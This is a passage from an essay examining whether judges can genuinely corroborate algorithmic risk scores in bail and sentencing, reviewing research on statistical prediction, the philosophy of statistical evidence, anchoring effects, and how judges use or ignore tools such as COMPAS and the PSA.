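Studies have favoured formulas over clinicians far more often than the reverse. Recht describes a meta-analysis from 2000 covering 136 comparisons. Formulas were more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, and the two were about equal in 48%. Clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. A 2006 review of 48 comparisons found that 52% favoured statistical methods and 10% clinicians.

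Recht thinks the rules of the contest favor statistical formulas. If both sides have the same data and whoever does best on average wins, the best possible strategy is to predict from the past rate among people with matching data, which is what a statistical formula is designed to do.

Meehl's contest does not settle whether a judge looking for corroboration can improve on the formula, because that judge is supposed to have more information than the formula does. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that where people have information missing from the data, even a very sophisticated algorithm may not be able to replace them. But in the laboratory forecasting tasks reported in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), participants used extra information less well than they could have and did not give it more weight over time. Court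 data would be needed to find out whether real judges have useful extra information.

Broken legs are rare in practice, but many facts seem special. A judge who hears that Hale has a new girlfriend or seems sorry may feel that this case is different, and would feel the same whether or not the fact predicted anything.

### Can group statistics support a claim about one person?

In 1942, the psychologist Gordon Allport raised an objection to group data similar to the one the Wisconsin justices later raised in *Loomis*. In a passage that Recht quotes, Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, whether he reoffends depends on reasons in his own life.

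The epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave a short reply ten years later, writing about medicine. He argued that if every patient is unique, doctors cannot learn from earlier patients either, and their own judgement has no basis. The same applies to judges, because a judge who thinks that a defendant with no fixed address may not return to court is also relying on what other people have done.

Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke made a more technical version of the objection in 2007. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) describes their argument and rejects it. The instruments they examined included the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, whose data covered 618 violent offenders. In the fifth of its nine risk categories, 35% of 116 people committed new violence. Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44%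 for the group, a standard measure of the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample. For an individual in that group, they gave an interval of 3% to 91%, and they concluded that errors this large made individual results "virtually meaningless".

They had calculated the wider interval by setting the sample size in the formula to 1. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, replied that the formula is meaningless when used this way, because the 35% came from 116 people, not one. Imrey and Dawid add that the calculation requires an impossible sample, in which 35% of a single person reoffends.

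Imrey and Dawid also explain why no better formula could fix the individual interval. Suppose 60% of people reoffend in each of two populations. In one, everybody has a 60% risk, while in the other, 60% are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. If you pick two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 36%, the chance that one does is 48%, and the chance that neither does is 16%. You therefore cannot tell which population you have by observing each person once. You would need repeated observations of the same people, and the instruments' data contained only one outcome for each person.

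According to Imrey and Dawid, Hart and his co-authors conceded part of one point but rejected most of the criticism. The critics seem clearly right about the statistics. A wide "individual" interval is not a reason to ignore a score, and Mossman and Sellke point out that a court still has to choose. If the court has a lawful threshold for detention and knows only a person's risk group, the sensible choice is to decide by whether the group's estimated rate is above or below that threshold.

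Part of the original worry remains. Imrey and Dawid distinguish *individualized* risk, the rate among people who share certain characteristics, from *individual* risk, which belongs to one person. Risk instruments provide only the former. People with the same score may differ a great deal in ways the score cannot show.

Corroborating evidence usually compares the defendant with a group too. If the judge adds that Hale has no fixed address, Hale is now compared with people who score 5 and have no fixed address, rather than with everyone who scores 5. The narrower group may be a better guide, but usually nobody has measured how its members behaved. If a judge must not detain Hale because of what similar people did, the same objection applies to most corroborating evidence.

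### Is a high probability enough?

Even an accurate probability might be the wrong kind of reason for punishing someone or holding them liable. Philosophers have argued about this mainly through invented trials. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson 1986) describes one in which a taxi drives Mrs Smith off the road at night. She can't see its colour, but Red Cab operates six of every ten cabs in town, so the chance that one of its taxis caused the crash is 60%. A civil claim normally needs only to be more likely than not, yet most people are uneasy about making Red Cab pay.

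Raising the probability does not remove the unease. In Thomson's criminal case, two men acting independently shoot at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. A single pellet kills the victim, and there is a 95% chance that it was Tice's. In a survey Thomson cites, more than two-thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95% or lower, yet convicting Tice of murder on this evidence seems wrong.

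Thomson thinks the statistics lack a causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says that the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain the testimony. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the crash. The number of red cabs in town explains neither. She argues that without a causal connection, a jury that reaches the right verdict has just been lucky, and she has "considerable sympathy" with the view that this makes the verdict unjust. She does not claim that witnesses are more reliable than statistics.

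A bail judge can never have the equivalent of the red-cab witness, because the new crime or missed court date has not happened yet. But the judge could have evidence like the drunken party. If Hale has told a friend that he is leaving the state, his plan would explain a missed court date. The date he missed last spring could also help, but only if the judge finds out why he missed it. If he had no way of getting to court then and still has none, he could miss the next date for the same reason.

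*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) explains the unease differently. It compares a 70% reliable witness who says a bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company with figures showing that the company owns 70% of local buses. If the bus had belonged to someone else, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but the ownership figures would have been the same. The paper calls the finding based on the witness "sensitive" to the truth.

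But they do not think courts should give up accuracy for sensitivity. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their own children, one that convicts only on this better kind of evidence and another that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. On that view, if a score makes detention decisions more accurate, the fact that it is statistical is not by itself a good objection.

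Courts are not consistent about this. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that they accept statistical evidence as sufficient in some cases about harm from toxic substances. In *Just probabilities*, Lee-Stronach (2024) uses Thomson's causal analysis to defend the view that legal standards of proof are simply probability thresholds. These arguments mostly concern whether someone did something in the past, so they apply only partly to bail, but Enoch and colleagues mention predictions of dangerousness as a case that raises the same problem.

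Their own reason for distrusting statistical evidence is its effect on incentives. Suppose nearly everyone at a stadium got in without paying, and a court will convict any spectator on that basis alone. Someone at the gate then has no legal reason to buy a ticket, because buying one will not affect the verdict.

How far this applies to a risk score depends on the score's inputs. Enoch and colleagues accept that using a person's record can give people a reason not to acquire one. Hale could have avoided the point for his missed court date by turning up, but he could do nothing about the two points for being 21.

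## Does seeing a score change how people judge the rest of the case?

A high score might change how the judge reads everything else in Daniel Hale's file. The calculations so far do not account for this, because they give each fact, such as a past conviction or a new job, the same weight whether or not the judge has seen the score.

Psychologists have studied this kind of influence, called anchoring, since at least 1974, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel that always stopped at 10 or 65. Tversky and Kahneman then asked them what percentage of UN members were African countries. Those who had spun a 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who had spun a 65 guessed 45%.

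### Random numbers and criminal sentences

Legal training does not seem to prevent this. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested German legal professionals in several experiments. For one, they recruited practising judges and prosecutors at a training conference, with 13 years' experience on average. The participants read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, and the relevant parts of the penal code. They also saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were told that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Each participant said whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw the nine-month demand gave longer sentences than those who saw the three-month demand.

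Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, as Englich (2006) concedes in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of this research. So in the next experiment, the participants set the prosecutor's demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. The average sentence was about five months after a three and eight months after a nine. These participants were junior lawyers with some experience of criminal cases, though people often retell the experiment as if they were judges. Afterwards, 79% of the participants said the number from the dice was not relevant to their decision.

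Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that experienced judges were also influenced by a sentencing demand from a first-year computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered a demand for 12 months. In these German studies, experienced professionals were more confident than inexperienced ones but just as easily influenced.

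*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, mostly lay people acting as jurors. In comparisons between people who saw a number and people who saw none, the average effect was 0.58 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw a high number would give a higher answer than about 72% of those who saw no number. In comparisons between a high number and a low one, the effect was 0.91 standard deviations.

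These averages may be somewhat too high, because Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that studies with larger effects were more likely to be published. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the number change the size of the effect. They had expected professionals to be less susceptible, because training helps people disregard irrelevant information and knowing similar cases gives them other numbers for comparison. So the German finding that experience offers no protection may not hold everywhere.

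A later meta-analysis of 2,601 results from all fields, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, also found a large average effect, which remained large after a correction for unpublished results. But the effect was smaller or absent when the number was merely in view, so a docket number on the front of Hale's file probably does little. His risk score is different because a judge who has to find support for it must think about whether it is right.

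### Does the number change the evidence or only the answer?

Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens, and the disagreement matters for corroboration. According to one theory, called selective accessibility, people who ask whether a number is right start by supposing that it is and recall facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind more easily when they make their final estimate. A judge who asked whether Hale's score of 5 was right would think first of the missed court date and the open charge, and might never consider his new job.

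Under the rival theory, scale distortion, a number changes only how people use the answer scale. Someone who has just read a demand for 34 months may consider 20 months a moderate sentence without changing their view of the crime. If this is right, a judge who had seen the score could still read the officer's statement as they would have without seeing the score. Bystranowski and colleagues think the evidence favours neither theory and that each may explain some cases.

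Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested the first theory in another experiment. Legal experts threw the dice and compared the result with the case. Before choosing a sentence, they sorted words into incriminating and exculpatory arguments as fast as they could. Those who had thrown a high number recognised incriminating arguments faster than those who had thrown a low one, which suggests that the number had changed which parts of the case were on their minds. This evidence is indirect, because people who recognise an argument faster may not give it more weight in their decision.

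Englich also describes an experiment in which experienced judges rated a set of defence arguments. The researchers then gave new participants either the three strongest or the three weakest, together with a high or low sentencing demand from the prosecutor. The demand affected the sentences, but the quality of the defence arguments had no detectable effect, even though the participants could tell, when asked, which arguments were strong. If judges treat evidence about a risk score the same way, they could recognise good evidence against it and still not act on it.

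The defence lawyer may not be much help either. In a related experiment, defence lawyers read about a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded a sentence of either 12 or 34 months, and then recommended a sentence themselves. Those who read the higher demand recommended longer sentences, although none said they had meant to move towards it.

Corroboration rules might even make anchoring stronger. In many anchoring experiments, participants compare the number with the right answer before giving their own estimate, while in others they only see the number. Bystranowski and colleagues expected anchoring to be stronger when participants make the comparison. If so, they point out, it would also be stronger wherever the law requires people to evaluate a number explicitly. A corroboration rule requires judges to evaluate the score in this way.

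### When the number is a risk score

A risk score, unlike a throw of the dice, contains information, so judges can sensibly adjust their estimates towards it. A judge who thought that Hale had a 10% chance of a new arrest would be right to raise that estimate after seeing his score of 5. The worry is what happens when the score is wrong.

Vaccaro and Waldo studied this in two 2019 experiments with lay people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 225 participants read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the profiles and was right 54.2% of the time. Another also saw each defendant's COMPAS score and was right 51.0% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time, so the participants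 would have been more accurate if they had copied its predictions.

In the second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo showed one group COMPAS scores lowered by three points and another group scores raised by three, within the limits of the scale. The participants then gave their own scores for the same 40 defendants. Those who saw the lowered scores gave 3.88 on average, and those who saw the raised scores gave 5.96.

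The participants' estimates moved with the false scores even though they had the defendant's age, charge and criminal record in front of them. They may have been acting rationally, because they thought the COMPAS scores were real, and it is reasonable to partly trust a tool that predicts better than you do. But a corroboration rule relies on judges to notice when a score is wrong.

An experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) seems to show much less influence. Participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, then saw the algorithm's prediction and could change their answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants changed their answer in only 7% of cases.

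### How small average effects can hide anchoring

These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Suppose people estimate the risk for four invented defendants, and seeing a score always moves their estimate 60% of the way towards it.

| Defendant | Estimate without the score | Score | Estimate with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 28% |
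| C | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| D | 70% | 60% | 64% |
| **Average** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The score has changed every estimate by more than half the available distance, but the average is unchanged. If we count any estimate over 50% as a prediction that the person will reoffend, all four predictions are also unchanged, and so is their accuracy. An experiment that measured only averages or yes-or-no answers would find no effect.

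Suppose a mistake with A's record produces a score of 90% instead of 40%. The estimate for A rises to 66%, and the prediction changes from no to yes. Scores that are close to what people already think, as Vaccaro and Waldo's unaltered scores may often have been, can't change their estimates much. An error can move a score further from what people think, so scores can have the most influence in the cases where a check is most necessary.

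*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) found this difference between estimates and yes-or-no answers in real data. Its 531 lay participants judged 40 people whom Pennsylvania courts had sentenced. About half made a first estimate, saw the score, and could then revise. On average, they moved their estimates 37% of the way towards the score, but they changed their yes-or-no prediction in only 10.2% of cases. That is close to the 7% in the earlier experiment, even though the scores had clearly affected what people thought.

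The participants' yes-or-no answers also often conflicted with their own probability estimates. In about a quarter of the cases where they put the chance of a new arrest below 50%, they still predicted one.

### An experiment that found no anchoring

Fogliato and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their participants did not anchor on the score. They use the word in a narrower sense than Vaccaro and Waldo, to mean the *extra* influence of seeing the score before forming a view. To test for it, they showed the other half of the participants the score and the case together from the start. The results are easiest to compare as the average distance between people's estimates and the score:

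- 18.8 percentage points for people who had not yet seen the score
- 16.1 points for people who saw it from the start
- 13.3 points for people who answered first, then saw it and could revise

Both groups who saw the score ended up closer to it. Surprisingly, people who had already committed to an answer ended up closer than people who saw the score at once. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that those who saw it at once may have wanted to show that they were doing the work and not just copying. The result is a reason to doubt that the order matters in the way the anchoring literature predicts, though other experiments on timing have had different results.

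The participants may not have read the cases carefully. Roughly 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed an attention check and could not continue. The remaining participants spent a median of ten seconds on each case. Fogliato and colleagues repeated the anchoring analysis without the fastest answers and still found no sign of anchoring.

### Can people tell a good score from a bad one?

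The influence of scores would be less of a problem if people relied on accurate scores and rejected inaccurate ones. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested whether people do this, using 554 Mechanical Turk workers who each estimated the risk for 25 defendants drawn from a set of 500. The researchers built a risk assessment instrument from US court data. Its AUC was 0.67, about the same as that of instruments courts use. Only some participants saw its scores.

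By chance, the scores were more accurate for some sets of 25 cases than for others. Participants' ratings of the instrument's accuracy had no detectable relationship with how accurate it had been on the cases they saw. Participants who were more confident in themselves tended to do slightly worse. Unlike the German defence lawyers, participants could generally tell how much the scores had influenced them.

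Seeing the scores helped participants make fewer false alarms, where they thought someone more likely than not to get into trouble but the person stayed out of it. The share of false alarms fell from 17.7% to 14.8%. But the instrument alone had a rate of 10.1%, so participants who departed from the scores often made their predictions worse. On average, participants who saw the scores moved 61% of the way from what people predicted without the score to the score itself.

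Participants were also more likely to rate the risk above the score when the defendant was young, was accused of a violent crime, had missed court before, or had more arrests and convictions. The score already accounted for all of these, so Green and Chen describe this as essentially counting the same features twice.

Perhaps people can't fairly be expected to recognise an accurate score without learning what happened to the defendants. Fogliato and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their own accuracy matched their actual accuracy only in the part of the survey that told them the outcome after each prediction. Judges seldom get feedback this quick or complete.

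### Different responses to Black and white defendants

Green and Chen also found that scores higher than people's unaided estimate influenced participants more when the defendant was Black. Participants moved 68% of the way towards these scores for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. Scores lower than the unaided estimate had about the same influence for both groups.

The effect on the estimates was smaller than that figure suggests. The higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. The 1.2-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was significant in an analysis that treated each prediction separately.

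Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same pattern and did not find it, but they used a much stricter standard of evidence. They had decided in advance to accept only results with less than a one-in-1,000 probability of arising by chance, and the probability for Green and Chen's 25.9% was about one in 50. Fogliato and colleagues' instrument also differed from Green and Chen's by including race as an input. For now, the unequal response is an unproven possibility that courts should test for.

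### How much should risk count?

A score could influence a judge's decision without changing the judge's estimate of risk. A judge who thinks Hale has a one-in-three chance of a new arrest still has to weigh that risk against his liberty, and seeing the risk as a number may make it seem more important.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an experiment with 2,140 lay people, designed to separate the two effects. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applicants for government home-improvement loans. Asking the decision-makers about risk would have drawn their attention to it, so Green and Chen had some participants estimate risks and others make the decisions. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a guide to how risky the decision-makers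 probably thought that person was.

When participants judged defendants, seeing the scores made their decisions depend more on risk. If they thought that a defendant had a 30% chance of missing court or being arrested, seeing the score reduced the chance of detention from about 28% to 22%, according to Green and Chen's statistical model. For a defendant at 60%, it raised the chance of detention from about 70% to 79%. Fewer people were detained overall, but the change benefited white defendants more. In simulations that isolated the effect of this change, the gap between the detention rates for Black and white defendants was 7.5 percentage points, compared with 5.6 without the change.

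In the loan decisions, seeing scores reduced the average estimate of an applicant's risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. The rejection rate stayed about the same, at 22.1% without scores and 23.1% with them, even though the lower estimates should have led to many more approvals. The participants seem to have become less willing to accept any given level of risk.

Participants do not appear to have noticed that seeing scores made them give risk more weight. Those who had seen scores before making decisions expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. Green and Chen had to use other people's estimates to infer how risky the decision-makers thought each person was, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. But corroboration cannot solve this problem. A judge might have plenty of independent evidence that Hale's score is right and still send him to jail only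 because seeing the score led the judge to give risk more weight than Hale's job or family.

### From lay people to judges

Most of these experiments on risk scores used lay people, but Green and Chen's 2021 paper describes one in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Showing them a risk assessment made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a better-off one. Averaging the two results would have hidden much of the effect. In a smaller experiment, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence when they saw the risk assessment, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. As Green and Chen point out, neither experiment shows whether the score changed people's estimates of the risk or how much weight they gave it.

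The lay experiments are worth taking seriously. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so they can be fairly sure that the scores caused the differences. They can also show false scores, which nobody should do in a real bail hearing. The German experiments suggest that legal training does not remove the basic tendency, and Fogliato and colleagues would not be surprised if judges' *predictions* changed in much the same way as their participants' did.

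Predicting risk is only part of what judges do. Fogliato and colleagues compared the participants' answers with what the Pennsylvania courts had decided. Among people convicted of drug offences, judges had sent 68% of those charged with felonies to jail or prison, but only 21% of those charged with misdemeanours. The two groups were rearrested at almost the same rate, 47% and 45%. The judges were presumably responding to how serious the offence was, so changing their estimate of the risk might have had little effect on the sentence.

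Judges may also respond to scores differently from people who first see them in an online survey. Judges have seen thousands of defendants, they have to defend their decisions in public, and some dislike the tools. Fogliato and colleagues suspect that judges overestimate their ability to predict, which could make them rely on scores less than lay people do. This would reduce the harm that inaccurate scores do to defendants, but also the benefit of accurate ones.

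These experiments differ from a courtroom most in the evidence available. Apart from race and gender, Green and Chen's participants saw only the facts that the instrument had used. Fogliato and colleagues gave theirs a subset of the instrument's inputs. Neither group had any independent evidence to find, and the best strategy was usually to follow the score. A judge at Hale's hearing may learn that Hale has a new job or is about to leave the state. The experiments don't show how well judges use such information, only that a score is likely to affect judges while they look for it.

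We can learn even less from experiments with bare numbers about how judges would respond to advice from a language model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose review mainly covers research from 2010 to 2025, found substantial gaps in what is known about how judges respond to AI advice, and they concentrate on instruments that produce scores. A language model can also give written reasons for its recommendation. If anchoring works by bringing supporting facts to mind, those reasons could strengthen it, because the model would supply the facts as well as the conclusion. But a judge can also check a written reason against the file and may find that it is false, which is harder to do with a bare score. These experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

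## Do judges use scores to support decisions they have already made?

In the anchoring experiments, people saw a number and their judgement moved towards it. Judge Horne, who sentenced Eric Loomis, said by contrast that he reached his findings first and then used COMPAS to corroborate them. As DeMichele and colleagues recount, the legal scholar Jerome Frank argued in 1930 that judges decide on hunches, and legal realists hold that they work out their reasons afterwards. If so, a judge could cite a risk score as a reason for a decision it hadn't affected.

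### A second opinion that agrees

To interpret their interviews, DeMichele and colleagues used the intuitive-override model, which Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich proposed in 2007. Under this model, judges usually start with a quick, intuitive answer, but slower reasoning can override it. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a risk score could prompt the slower reasoning, but they did not test the model.

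In interviews in three cities that adopted the PSA early, the judges who liked the PSA best recommended it for younger and less experienced colleagues. In their own cases, they tended to see it as confirming a decision they had already reached. One enthusiastic judge saw little need for the score to override his intuition, but he would still override the score if the case involved a weapon or the defendant had known mental health problems.

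Forming a view before seeing the score prevents the score from anchoring that view. If a separate forecast then matches the view, that could be real support. But DeMichele and colleagues found that judges valued the PSA more when it counted the things they already looked for. The judges who most favoured the PSA cared about missed court dates, violent charges and recent convictions. These overlap heavily with the PSA's inputs, so for those judges the score was hardly a separate forecast.

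### When judges mention the score

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) gives the fullest account of how judges use scores in bail hearings. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of the judges then assigned to those hearings. Esthappan also interviewed prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts. Court staff and lawyers said hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most commonly about five.

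Many judges relied on scores when they were short of time. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said that when he sees a high score, he looks for the reason behind it to decide whether he agrees. That is close to what a real check requires. But he also said the score was most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file, so he relied on it most when he could do little to check it.

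Judges also cited scores to protect themselves from criticism. Judge Hall admitted sometimes using a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed, such as releasing someone the victim wanted locked up. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with a statement that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the judge's decisions. When the score was politically inconvenient, judges habitually said "despite the [risk score]" and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

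Judges most often set a score aside when they thought it overstated or understated the risk. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing about a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. The defendant's score was high because of a long criminal record, but she rejected the recommendation for maximum conditions or electronic monitoring. Months later, Esthappan watched her handle six cases in half an hour from a standard script. In the seventh, a public defender argued for release because the defendant had a low score. She interrupted him to order detention because the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

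Both decisions are defensible. The instrument did not take the weapon into account, and a judge might reasonably doubt that an old record is very informative about a 62-year-old. But judges also used their own moral views of particular charges to test whether a score was right. Judge Miller recommended following the instrument for people "you're going to give" a release without restrictive conditions, and going outside its guidance when the case didn't seem to match. A judge who follows this advice chooses release before consulting the score.

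Esthappan argues that scores helped judges' decisions look justified to the public and within the court. Judges in two of the four counties had to stand for re-election. They feared news stories about a person they had released hurting someone, but faced no similar scrutiny for jailing a low-risk person unnecessarily. Esthappan concludes that judges used scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, but the examples are more mixed. Hall used a score to defend leniency, and Garcia rejected one in order to be lenient. Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky also suggests that a lenient recommendation can protect judges from blame for releasing people.

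These are mainly judges' own accounts, and Esthappan notes that they do not systematically show how scores affected release decisions. The risk of double counting differed between courts. In three of the four counties, the instrument counted education or employment as well as criminal history, so a defendant's unemployment might not be independent evidence. The fourth county's instrument relied mainly on criminal history, and pretrial officers added information from interviews to the file, so judges there had a better chance of finding independent evidence.

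### Judges who ignored a request for more evidence

In July 2020, Pennsylvania introduced an instrument meant to make judges seek more information about the people they sentence. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, explains that it adds up points for facts such as age and prior convictions to predict whether someone will be convicted again after sentencing. Judges never see the points. If the predicted risk is low or high, they see "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a report on the person's background before sentencing. If it is in between, they see "NA".

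Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties and found that they overwhelmingly ignored the state's risk assessment instrument. They called it "useless" and "a non-thing". Even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked this version. Pruss attributes this more to how the courts were organised than to individual judges' distrust of algorithms. Counties already had their own habits for ordering background reports, the state sentencing commission had removed much of the instrument's content after years of criticism, and judges received poor information about it. In its own early analysis, the commission found no effect of the instrument on sentences.

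This is discouraging, because a corroboration rule requires something similar to a prompt to seek more information. The missing score may also have mattered, since a judge cannot cite "Additional Information" to justify a harsh or lenient sentence when the same words appear for high-risk and low-risk people. Getting the extra evidence also has drawbacks. Probation officers had warned that the instrument would add to their workload, and Pruss notes that defendants might spend longer in jail as a result.

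Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part. Those who did probably knew more about risk instruments than most judges, so other judges may have paid even less attention to this one.

### Changing the inputs to get the right score

Some officials do more than ignore a score they dislike. Sarah Brayne studied Los Angeles police officers who used PredPol, a crime prediction system, and Angèle Christin studied judges and prosecutors who used a pretrial instrument. According to Pruss, both groups worried that the technology would expose their work to surveillance and limit their discretion, so they dragged their feet or manipulated the data to make the system useless.

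Brayne and Christin combined this fieldwork in a 2021 article. Esthappan cites it, along with earlier research, for the finding that court officers sometimes "game" an instrument to produce a score closer to their own opinion. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, draw the broader lesson from Brayne and Christin's work that instruments tend to move discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of an organisation instead of removing it.

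A probation officer who thinks a defendant is dangerous may rate the defendant's attitude harshly to raise the risk score. A judge who later sees a worrying report and a high score may think that each supports the other, although both express the officer's opinion. Officers have less room to inflate a score with the PSA, which counts recorded facts, than with an instrument like the LSI-R, which asks them to judge attitudes.

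### Judges who assess their own decisions

Lidén, Gräns and Juslin tested whether an earlier decision changes how judges see the evidence. They gave 64 Swedish judges eight written criminal cases. The judges either decided for themselves whether to detain the suspect or learned what a colleague had decided. They then rated the evidence and the defendant's trustworthiness, and decided whether he was guilty.

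According to the summary in Berthet (2022), *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, judges were more likely to convict defendants they had detained themselves than defendants a colleague had detained. They also rated the evidence of guilt as stronger when they had made the detention decision.

Judges in both situations knew that the suspect was in detention, so any belief that detained people are usually guilty should have affected both groups. The researchers attribute the difference to confirmation bias. A judge who has detained someone may give more credit to evidence that makes the detention look right.

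But part of the difference could have arisen without the earlier decision biasing any judge. Suppose ten judges read the same case. Six find the evidence strong, detain the suspect and later convict him, while the other four release and acquit him. If ten similar judges are instead told that a colleague detained him, the six who find the evidence strong will still convict, but the other four will acquit. The conviction rate for a detained suspect is then 100% when the same judge made both decisions and 60% when a colleague ordered the detention, although nobody changed their mind. Judges who choose to detain are more likely to find the evidence strong in the first place, so the raw difference may overstate self-confirmation.

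A second study by the same researchers, *From devil's advocate to crime fighter* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, 2019), also suggests that committing to a decision affects how people assess a case. It found that Swedish prosecutors were reasonably balanced before and while deciding whether to charge someone, but showed a more guilt-confirming mindset after pressing charges. Students given the same task leaned towards guilt throughout when the suspect was under arrest. Experience may have helped the prosecutors stay balanced until they pressed charges. But their role also changes at that point, because a prosecutor who has charged someone is expected to argue the case.

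Reading someone else's risk assessment may influence people less than making a decision themselves. In *Justice at Risk?*, De Beuf, van Es and colleagues (2025) gave an ambiguous assault case to 604 students in Belgium and the Netherlands and 75 Belgian adults eligible for jury service. Some participants read that the defendant had a high risk of reoffending, some read that he had a low risk, and the rest read nothing about his risk. The information had no detectable effect on guilty verdicts or on how participants rated the evidence, though those told he was low-risk found his claim of innocence more credible.

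De Beuf and colleagues had expected high-risk information to make the other evidence look worse through coherence-based reasoning, the tendency to reinterpret separate pieces of evidence until they fit together. They cite earlier experiments in which an initial belief in a suspect's guilt changed how people rated one piece of evidence, such as an alibi, which then changed how they rated the next. Their own study did not find this effect with risk information, but it did not test judges, and they call for the study to be repeated with judges.

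None of these experiments asked a judge to find support for a risk score. They also used written cases, and Berthet points out that judges often dismiss such research because it does not involve real decisions. Still, the Swedish results raise concern about a judge who decides to jail Daniel Hale and must then assess whether the evidence for jailing him is good enough.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

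People can also follow advice that fits a stereotype about the person it concerns and give less weight to advice that does not. Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In survey experiments in the Netherlands, they showed people a prediction about a teacher's performance together with other evidence that contradicted it.

In the first experiment, 605 participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert, so there was no evidence of automation bias. In the second, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

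A third experiment, with civil servants, did not find selective adherence. Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud. Their explanation is plausible, but it is also possible that the second result does not apply to civil servants.

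Riley (2024) cites research suggesting that judges' overrides more often favour white defendants and disadvantage Black and Latino ones, which gives some reason to think judges may use scores to support decisions they have already made. A judge could accept a score of 5 as confirmation for one defendant and dismiss it for another with the same record. Each decision might look reasonable, and someone would have to compare many cases to see the pattern.

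### Why such a decision can pass on paper

Suppose the judge dislikes Hale because he was rude to the arresting officer, and decides to keep him in jail without having looked at the PSA. The judge then sees that the PSA gives Hale a score of 5 for risk of a new arrest, and writes that the score, the missed court date and the open shoplifting charge all support detention.

Suppose police had never charged Hale with shoplifting, so his score was only 3. The judge could write that detention was necessary "despite" the score, because Hale had a conviction and had missed court. The judge would jail Hale either way, without mentioning his rudeness in either explanation.

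The first explanation could satisfy a corroboration rule because the judge has cited evidence besides the score. The rule might not apply to the second, because it governs only how judges use scores, and a judge can stop using a score that conflicts with their decision.

Agreement between the score and the other evidence is informative if they could have disagreed and the judge would have reported the disagreement. Here, the judge made the decision first and then chose what to report.

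Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. These figures cannot show whether judges were following the instrument or had independently reached the same conclusions from the same criminal records.

### Could this be good judgement?

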